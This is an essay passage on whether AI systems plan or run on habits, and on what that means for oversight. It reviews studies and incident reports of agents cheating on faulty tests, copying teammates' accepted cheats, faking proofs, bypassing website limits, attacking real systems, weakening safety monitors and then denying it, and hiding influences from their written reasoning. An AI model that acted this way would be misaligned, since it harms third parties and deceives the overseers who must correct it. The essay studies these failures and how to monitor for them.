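The network's predicted forces were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described those forces. They got five different laws, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on the predictions of a much simpler method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities. A search for formulas will return something even from predictions that are mostly noise, so the result is better evidence that the network had no general law of force than that it had five bad ones.

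The researchers gave a smaller version of the test to three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five solar systems and a few of the forces, and had to supply the rest of the forces. Most of the results were poor, although all three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the problem before they could apply what they knew. Five solar systems are also too few to support firm conclusions, and all three models are now out of date.

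Yildirim and Paul had found a similar gap in 2023. They asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten. Newer models may not make this mistake, but the result shows that a right answer can depend more on familiar wording than on an understanding of how balls and boxes behave.

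Partial rules can also be reliable. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another group responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and gives a last digit of 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. Claude doesn't carry the one, although it said it did when asked about its method.

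Lindsey and colleagues confirmed by intervention that these rules affect the model's output. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in an academic citation, where Claude had to predict the year of publication from a journal's volume number and the year it was founded. When the researchers replaced them with features for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore uses the same rule in quite different contexts, and the rule has the effect its description predicts. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". These heuristics may work very well together, but their failures may be strange. In this example, an estimate that was too high by more than a few units would give 105 rather than 95.

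### How a network comes to learn Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether transformers find physical laws depends heavily on how they are trained. In the planetary experiment, Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, and it learned their order only roughly. It therefore couldn't measure distances accurately and could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

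Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. Then they varied the network's context length, the number of past positions it could see.

Two positions are enough if the network knows the force. With time steps of length Δt and a sun at the origin, the next position is approximately

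**r**(next) = 2**r**(now) − **r**(before) − GM **r**(now) Δt² / |**r**(now)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. With GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet on a circular orbit that has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) would go on to (1.020, 0.199) without the pull. The pull moves it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the next point on the circle.

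With a hundred positions, the network can instead work out the planet's elliptical orbit and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are ellipses. Linear probes suggested that the networks learned different descriptions depending on context length. With a context length of 2, the probes could read the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the dimensions of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With a context length of 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse with about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9.

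The Keplerian network also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Selecting the more accurate network on ordinary orbits would therefore mean selecting the one that encoded less information about forces. If a rocket engine pushed the planet off course, the old ellipse would no longer describe its path, while a calculation from forces would only need an extra term. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to handle such changes better, but they didn't test this.

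Their reply has two weaknesses. They relied on probes alone, so they showed that the networks contained the force or the ellipse but not that the networks used it. Their task was also easier, because GM had the same value in every solar system. In Vafa and colleagues' data the suns had different masses, so a network limited to two positions would lack information it needed about how strongly an unfamiliar sun pulls.

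### What decides the mix

The two sets of findings are compatible because a network can have an accurate model of one small part of its world, plan a few steps ahead in some tasks, and handle the rest with rules that work in familiar cases. Yildirim and Paul expect this, because a full model takes a lot of computation and a coarse one is good enough for most tasks. The theorem on general agents is also consistent with the taxi and orbit results, since it applies to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, and the taxi and orbit networks were each trained on a single task.

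What a network learns depends heavily on what its training penalises. The Othello network had to produce legal moves, so it didn't need to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves. The Sokoban agent failed the level if it pushed a box into a corner, so looking ahead helped it a great deal. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training encourages planning much less. If the model wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", the text still supplies "an" before the next prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, developers who train language models as agents by rewarding them for finishing long tasks are also training them to plan.

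The orbit and rhyme results fit Brooks's view best. The transformer predicted orbits very accurately without a general law of force, and the Qwen models looked back at the text for the rhyme only when they needed it. Brooks was also right that observers credit systems with more internal structure than they have, and the probes at the line break show that even an observer who looks inside can make this mistake. The Sokoban agent and, in some poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku are evidence against his view, because they settled on an outcome in advance and acted to bring it about, although nobody had designed them to. These plans are a bigger problem for his view than the Othello board is, because he had allowed for partial models of the world.

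Engineers cannot infer from these findings what a particular new system contains. Planning in the Qwen models developed separately for each task, so even a thorough study of how a model rhymes would be a poor guide to whether it plans ahead when it reorganises a company's files.

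## Whether harmful behaviour needs a plan, and how much the surroundings decide

Safety researchers worried about what a network might plan to do long before anyone had found a plan inside a model-free one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and that this objective might differ from the one its developers intended. The network would behave well as long as both objectives required the same actions. If it also understood that people would retrain it once they saw its real aim, it would have a reason to hide that aim until they could no longer intervene.

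An AI system can be misaligned without being a learned planner with a wrong aim, though many people still mean such a planner when they talk about misaligned AI. It may have learned a rule that matched people's purpose in training but doesn't match it in other situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Or it may have a bad habit, such as looking for a way round whatever blocks it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) gives a small example, in which AI agents tried other commands after the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A habit like this may have no objective behind it, so an overseer can't count on finding one inside the system, as they could hope to with a planner.

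### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

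Running right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so training did nothing to make the agent prefer the coin. The agent was a feedforward network, which computes each move from what is on the screen and keeps no memory between moves. A rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way", which Agre and Chapman could have wired into Pengi, would explain most of what it did.

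The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. If it had been trying to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or turned back. It reached the wall in 114 runs and kept going right in all of them. Training also used a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each position. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have wrongly concluded that it was trying to reach the wall, when it had learned to go right.

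Success rates can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But developers can only make such changes if they know which two things training has failed to separate. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, and it would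 have been hard to predict beforehand whether it had learned "yellow" or "line".

A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. One explanation is that collecting keys had been a good guide to reward in training, and an easier one to learn from because keys turned up more often than rewards did. This is simpler than supposing that the agent was a far-sighted planner, though the behaviour does look like the resource hoarding that people who warn about AI risk expect from such planners.

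Langosco and colleagues call these agents goal-directed, but they define the term by behaviour. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were an unoptimised device. In a small grid world, one agent ran to the goal's old position. Its path had a negative log probability of 14.1 on the first assumption and 30 on the second, which makes the path about e¹⁵·⁹, or eight million, times as likely if the agent was pursuing a reward. A simple rule can pass this test as easily as a planner can. Langosco and colleagues say that misgeneralisation can occur without a learned optimiser and that their experiments don't demonstrate one. They still think misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because the agent uses all its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

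### Which harms need foresight

Sustained concealment is hard without prediction. Suppose an agent alters a company's accounts in January and the auditors come in March. To keep the change hidden, it has to anticipate what they will compare, alter the matching records in advance, and give consistent answers to people who may talk to each other. Behaving well for months to win more access is hard for the same reason. Both are what Clark called representation-hungry tasks, because the agent has to act on something that hasn't happened yet, such as the audit.

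Many other harms need much less planning. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A little more foresight would have prevented the harm.

A single lie doesn't need much of a plan either, because a model can deny something when asked without having prepared the denial. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

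The available records contain far more cases of overstepping than of long deception. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user-reported incidents. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 0.4% as hidden backdoors. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and found no long-horizon strategic deception. Both records are biased towards undercounting deception, because users and monitors are least likely to notice the deceptions that work.

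Today's models are also capable of concealment. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change or coached a person who was acting for them. In some of its cases, the blog judges that the agent acted against instructions for a motive of its own, such as protecting another model. Because researchers designed the situations, the cases show that models can behave this way but not how often they do.

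### An ant on a beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, described an ant crossing a beach. The ant heads roughly for home and turns aside whenever it meets a pebble or a steep ripple of sand. Its path twists and doubles back because the beach is uneven, but somebody who saw only a drawing of the path might think the ant had planned an elaborate route. Simon thought that people's behaviour might be complicated for much the same reason.

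The ant does have an aim, though. If somebody flattened the beach, the ant's path would straighten but still end at the nest. We can separate the ant's contribution from the beach's only by changing the beach and seeing what stays the same.

The same test works for misconduct by AI systems. If the surroundings drive it, its rate should change a lot when researchers change the surroundings but keep the same model, and different models should behave alike in the same surroundings. If a stable aim drives it, a model should keep misbehaving when the surroundings change, and models with different aims should behave differently in identical conditions. But a cunning system might misbehave only where it expected to get away with it, so its conduct would also vary with the surroundings. Large variation is therefore good evidence against a simple fixed aim but weaker evidence against a well-hidden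 one.

### One cheat in a shared file

The largest study of the first kind is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. It describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, as if a test of an addition program expected 2 + 2 to equal 5, so correct code always failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by stopping to report the faulty test. It could also cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one case, which its instructions explicitly forbade.

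When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, marked as accepted if it had passed the tests. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the lone agents that read this sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents that didn't read it.

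Once the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The models' weights were the same throughout. An agent only had to read a file and add a line of code to behave this way, so it didn't need to look ahead.

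Agents may copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance gives permission, or because it demonstrates a method that works where every honest attempt has failed. Both explanations are plausible and seem partly right. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file also noted that the acceptance had been withdrawn after an audit, which suggests that permission matters. But 68% is still high, which suggests that the method matters too. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated.

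Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the file was unlabelled, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. With one unlabelled cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

The tendency to cheat also seems to have come mostly from the text in front of the agents, much as the Qwen models find their rhymes by looking back at the earlier text. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), even though the file was empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating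 had reached 30% by the end of the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. If the agents had acquired a lasting aim, it should have survived the change of problem.

All of this fits the ant very well, except for the behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5, which is a large exception. In 84 runs it saw the same cheat being accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time.

The exact rates may not carry over to other work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and one model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for about four fifths of the agents. But a rise from 4% to 94% is too large for details of the set-up to explain.

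### Real websites and false simulations

In October 2026 Anthropic published a review of unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around the sites' restrictions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude had also exploited server flaws, reused access tokens and sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

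Most of this looks like a habit of working around obstacles. When something blocked the agent's task, it tried another way, where a careful person would have stopped. Each step needed some skill but little foresight. A test on a practice site would have done no harm.

In a more serious group of cases, testers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the testers' configuration had connected the tests to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, an internal research model attacked other outside systems, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code. SecurityWeek reports that fifteen third parties installed the package and that the model used it to get into a real security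 vendor's systems.

Claude Mythos 5 went to considerable lengths to do this, so it may well have been planning. But any plan it had served the task people had set. Much of the damage came from the surroundings, where a real company looked like part of an exercise. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, which also suggests the set-up mattered. The set-up can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic was concerned that one model had disregarded the possibility that it was harming real systems, and said this kind of behaviour had changed considerably in models trained since.

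Anthropic also searched its other recent evaluations for escapes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, where the company had used its own containment software, it found no model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find models using gaps that people had left by mistake, much as an ant would walk through a gap in a wall without having looked for one.

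The two OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring are harder to classify. One of them later falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that such behaviour could be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that removes whatever slows its task would behave this way, and so would an agent that objected to being watched. We can't tell which kind either agent was, because nobody tested the same agents in different surroundings.

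### The same scenarios with different models

Surroundings don't settle everything, since different models cheat at very different rates in identical tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives each of 20 models the same 25 scenarios and averages the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports that the rates at the high end were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

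The scores near the top are too imprecise to rank. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and with five repeats of each test, one bad run in a single scenario could produce a score of 0.8%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Google's models also differ widely from each other, so the maker alone doesn't determine the result.

However, an average can't show that a model has a stable aim. Gemini 3.8 Flash would score about 63% if it always cheated in nearly 16 of the scenarios and never in the rest, or if it cheated in about five out of eight runs in each scenario. Only the second pattern would suggest a tendency that persists across scenarios, and that tendency might still be a habit rather than an aim.

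The British tests found smaller differences. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese report on the study, the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The institute attributed the behaviour largely to training techniques and not just to model capability.

A model may follow the rules only because it can't find a way to break them, so its inclination to cheat is easy to confuse with its ability. The non-profit research group EleutherAI separated the two in *Investigating reward hacking*. The group gave two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, the same further training on examples of exploits. When asked to look for new kinds of exploit, the models did about equally well, each finding about 35%. But they differed in how readily they cheated without being asked. GPT-OSS still exploited the flaw in about 25%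 of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

Agents in the same environment can also behave differently. In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported on 100 agents that were working on mathematical proofs and had been told not to cheat. One found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fake proofs. According to tbreak, the agents "solved" their remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating. Whether an agent cheated or reported cheating may have depended a good deal on what it happened to read, and when.

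In other cases, agents' inclinations determined which influences reached them. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board while trying to deceive the scorer of a cybersecurity test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. If so, the board spread bad behaviour mainly among agents that had already begun to misbehave.

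How models compare may also change with the setting. Vaid points to another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In the British tests on cybersecurity tasks, the two models were close, at 9.1% and 11.4%. It makes more sense to ask how a model responds to particular surroundings than to rank models as honest or dishonest. Changing either a model's policy or what it observes can change its behaviour.

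### Random and systematic errors

A stable aim should also show up when a model attempts the same task many times, because the model should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models on each task at least 30 times in most of their experiments and dividing the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

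Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the total error that comes from variance.

For coding tasks, they scored each test as 1 if the agent's program passed and 0 if it failed. If the program passes a given test in a fraction *p* of attempts, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The random share is then simply *p*:

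| Attempts that pass | Error | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Nine in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Across science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, the random share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This may be partly because harder tasks take longer, but even on the same task, the random share was much larger in longer attempts than in shorter ones, although both succeeded about as often. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every attempt. One would expect more consistent responses from a system with a settled wish to stay on.

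Model size had a less consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors on easy questions were more systematic. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed level or grew with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. This is a toy version of the learned planner that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

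Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the models they tested are now well behind the best, and the share of error that is random doesn't measure harm. That share can also mislead when failures are rare. If an agent deliberately made the program fail in one attempt in ten, always in the same way, 90% of its error would count as random by the arithmetic above.

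They also picked tasks whose scoring matched what people wanted, and they warn that systematic error could dominate where the two differ. Vaid's faulty test is such a case. If each cheat counts as an error and all the problems are treated alike, the random share of the error is one minus the rate of cheating. That share was 96% among agents that saw only honest work and 6% among those that saw an accepted cheat. An entry in a file thus changed the same model's errors from almost entirely random to almost entirely systematic. Consistent misconduct can therefore come from the surroundings, without any stable aim.

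Averaging several attempts reduces random error, because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, but it doesn't reduce bias. It also helps little with actions in the world, such as sending an email, because an agent can't take the action several times and keep only the average.

### How surroundings get into the model

Training blurs the line between model and surroundings, because a model's inclinations come partly from the environments in which it learned. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model trained on real coding environments where cheating earned reward. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. A shortcut on coding tests had developed into something much closer to a wrong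 aim.

Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This complicates the test with the ant, because the model's behaviour varied with its surroundings but it also had a bad disposition that carried over from one task to another.

Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that is accepted and then stored in a shared memory or a training set would do this kind of lasting damage. The agent that found the loophole in DeepMind's proof checker had already saved the trick in its own memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs.

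## What overseers can check when there is no explicit plan

Anyone who had read that agent's memory could have found the loophole, but few problems are written down so clearly. When a system has no explicit plan, an overseer can still read what the system writes as it works, examine its internal states, infer its predictions from its choices, or watch how it behaves in many different environments.

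### Plans and notebooks

Today's language models usually write out some reasoning before they act or answer, and this often looks like a plan. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, gives a reason to be careful about treating it as one. Suchman had studied people struggling with a photocopier whose help system assumed that they were carrying out a plan. She concluded that plans are resources for action but do not determine it. One of her examples is a canoeist who plans to run some rapids by keeping left, passing between two rocks and then cutting to the right. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current and may do something else. The plan is still useful because it gets the canoe into a good position. Someone who had read it would know roughly where the canoe was going, but not how it would get past the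 rocks.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to take written notes more seriously. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the street, just as someone else would remember it. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always carries it, consults it readily and trusts its contents. If someone changed the address, Otto would go to the wrong street.

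A language model's written reasoning can work like Otto's notebook, since the model reads back its own text before producing the next word. It can also be more like the canoeist's plan, or like an excuse for an answer the model would have given anyway. Researchers can find out which by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

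### What the writing leaves out

A common test of written reasoning uses a planted hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint of the kind described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably decided the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

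Young ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

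Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Helpful hints can include leaked answers, which an overseer would want to know about. In another experiment Young cites, models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

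These percentages depend a good deal on how researchers count. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint did not influence that answer, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, someone who adds up a bill again because a friend questioned the total can describe the calculation honestly without mentioning the friend's question.

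Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in what they tell the user, but final answers may also be shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, an overseer should read the reasoning and not rely on the answer. Asking the model afterwards is no substitute, since models often don't admit to cheating. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models described cheating as wrong less than half the time.

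### Work that needs no notes

Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. But this advantage is largest when the model has to write out its reasoning to complete the task.

In 2025, that was true of fairly short tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a chain of simple steps, each of which required retrieving an item and combining it with the result so far. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could complete no more than about six steps at once, but with it they completed many more. For a longer chain, the text served as external memory, like Otto's notebook, so a reader could expect to find the intermediate results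 there.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, including some that require an immediate numerical answer. British tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI tested oversight of Astra by having a second model judge its behaviour from its reasoning, its actions or both. The monitor's score depends on the share of bad cases it catches and the share of innocent ones it clears. If the score were simply the product of the two, a monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it generally did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely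 closed when the two models wrote similar amounts.

In two tests it stayed open. One concerned destructive actions. In the other, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question, and the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent case for them. On coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI notes that this is not necessarily deliberate, but a reader of the reasoning could miss the workaround either way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results underline the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

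Reading an agent's notes is therefore a good way to check for long calculations and elaborate schemes, but it works poorly for habits, which an agent can act on without writing anything down. For example, the agent that deleted another team's 9,100 MB file did not need notes to do so.

### Detecting something without explaining it

Overseers may learn things from a model's activations that its writing doesn't show. *Section 4a*, part of a digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says researchers regularly found internal signs of rule violation and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning gave no indication of either.

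Researchers can train a probe to recognise a property that concerns them from a model's activations. They have to assume that the property leaves a trace there and that the trace looks much the same in new situations, but not that a plan is stored in any particular place. A model whose competence is spread over hundreds of rules of thumb may still be in a detectably different state when it is writing malicious code.

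Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that there are strict limits to what anyone can find inside a language model. If somebody fully explained a model by writing human-readable rules for its behaviour on every input, the rules would amount to an expert system. Engineers in the 1980s built these programs by interviewing experts and coding their answers as rules. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist. Cheng compares the models to Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the force he has just used, and each of these depends on the others. Dreyfus had made a similar argument about expert drivers and chess players.

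The argument proves less than Cheng claims. The old expert systems contained only the rules that people managed to write down, so their weakness is little evidence about rules that nobody has written. A language model runs on a digital computer, so its program and weights are already a complete set of discrete rules, though one far too long to understand by reading. That supports the ordinary view that tacit skill involves too much detail to write out. Cheng rejects this view and holds that writing it out is impossible in principle. Researchers can also explain parts of a valuable skill. Taufeeque and colleagues understood their Sokoban network's planning well enough to make it solve a much larger board.

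An overseer rarely needs to put the skill into words. A breath test, for example, can show that a driver is drunk without relying on a theory of how people steer. Cheng accepts that local, approximate knowledge of a network is valuable for safety. For the rest, Cheng would rely on outside constraints, much as Brooks would.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, show that a small probe can monitor a much larger language model. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam, the model it monitored, has 501 billion. After each word fragment, the probe updates a small running memory and produces a harm score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of conversation so that the score would rise at a harmful request and fall again if Beam refused.

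With the alarm threshold set so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, it detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. A probe this small can't contain much hacking skill, so it must be using distinctions that Beam's processing has already made.

However, another language model labeled the conversations by reading them, so the experiment shows that the probe can find harm that a careful reader would also find, and can do so quickly and with little compute. The experiment didn't test whether the probe can find harm that no reader could see.

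False alarms are a practical problem too. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful. A monitor that catches 93% of those and flags 5% of the others raises 930 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Ordinary conversations should cause fewer false alarms than the difficult set did, but someone still has to sort through the alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that pairing a probe with a language model that also classifies conversations gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

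### When the trace moves

Kramár and colleagues also found that existing probes performed badly when moved from short texts to long ones. This is a serious weakness when monitoring agents, because an agent's record grows with every command it issues. New probe designs handled long texts, but they generalised broadly only when the researchers also trained them on varied material. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

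Other traces are more stable. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model loses track of which obligation belongs to which party in a text. A probe trained once and then left unchanged detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did. Its advantage held on all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material changed, and on five of the six when two of these changed together. The researchers also used a probe to correct the models. When the probe disagreed with a model's output, they shifted the activations towards the probe's reading, and accuracy rose on all eight models in that test. They detected and corrected errors without a full account of how the models read.

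A probe can only detect what the system represents. If an agent deletes a file without representing that anyone else needs it, its activations may contain no sign of harm.

### Looking for a fault nobody has described

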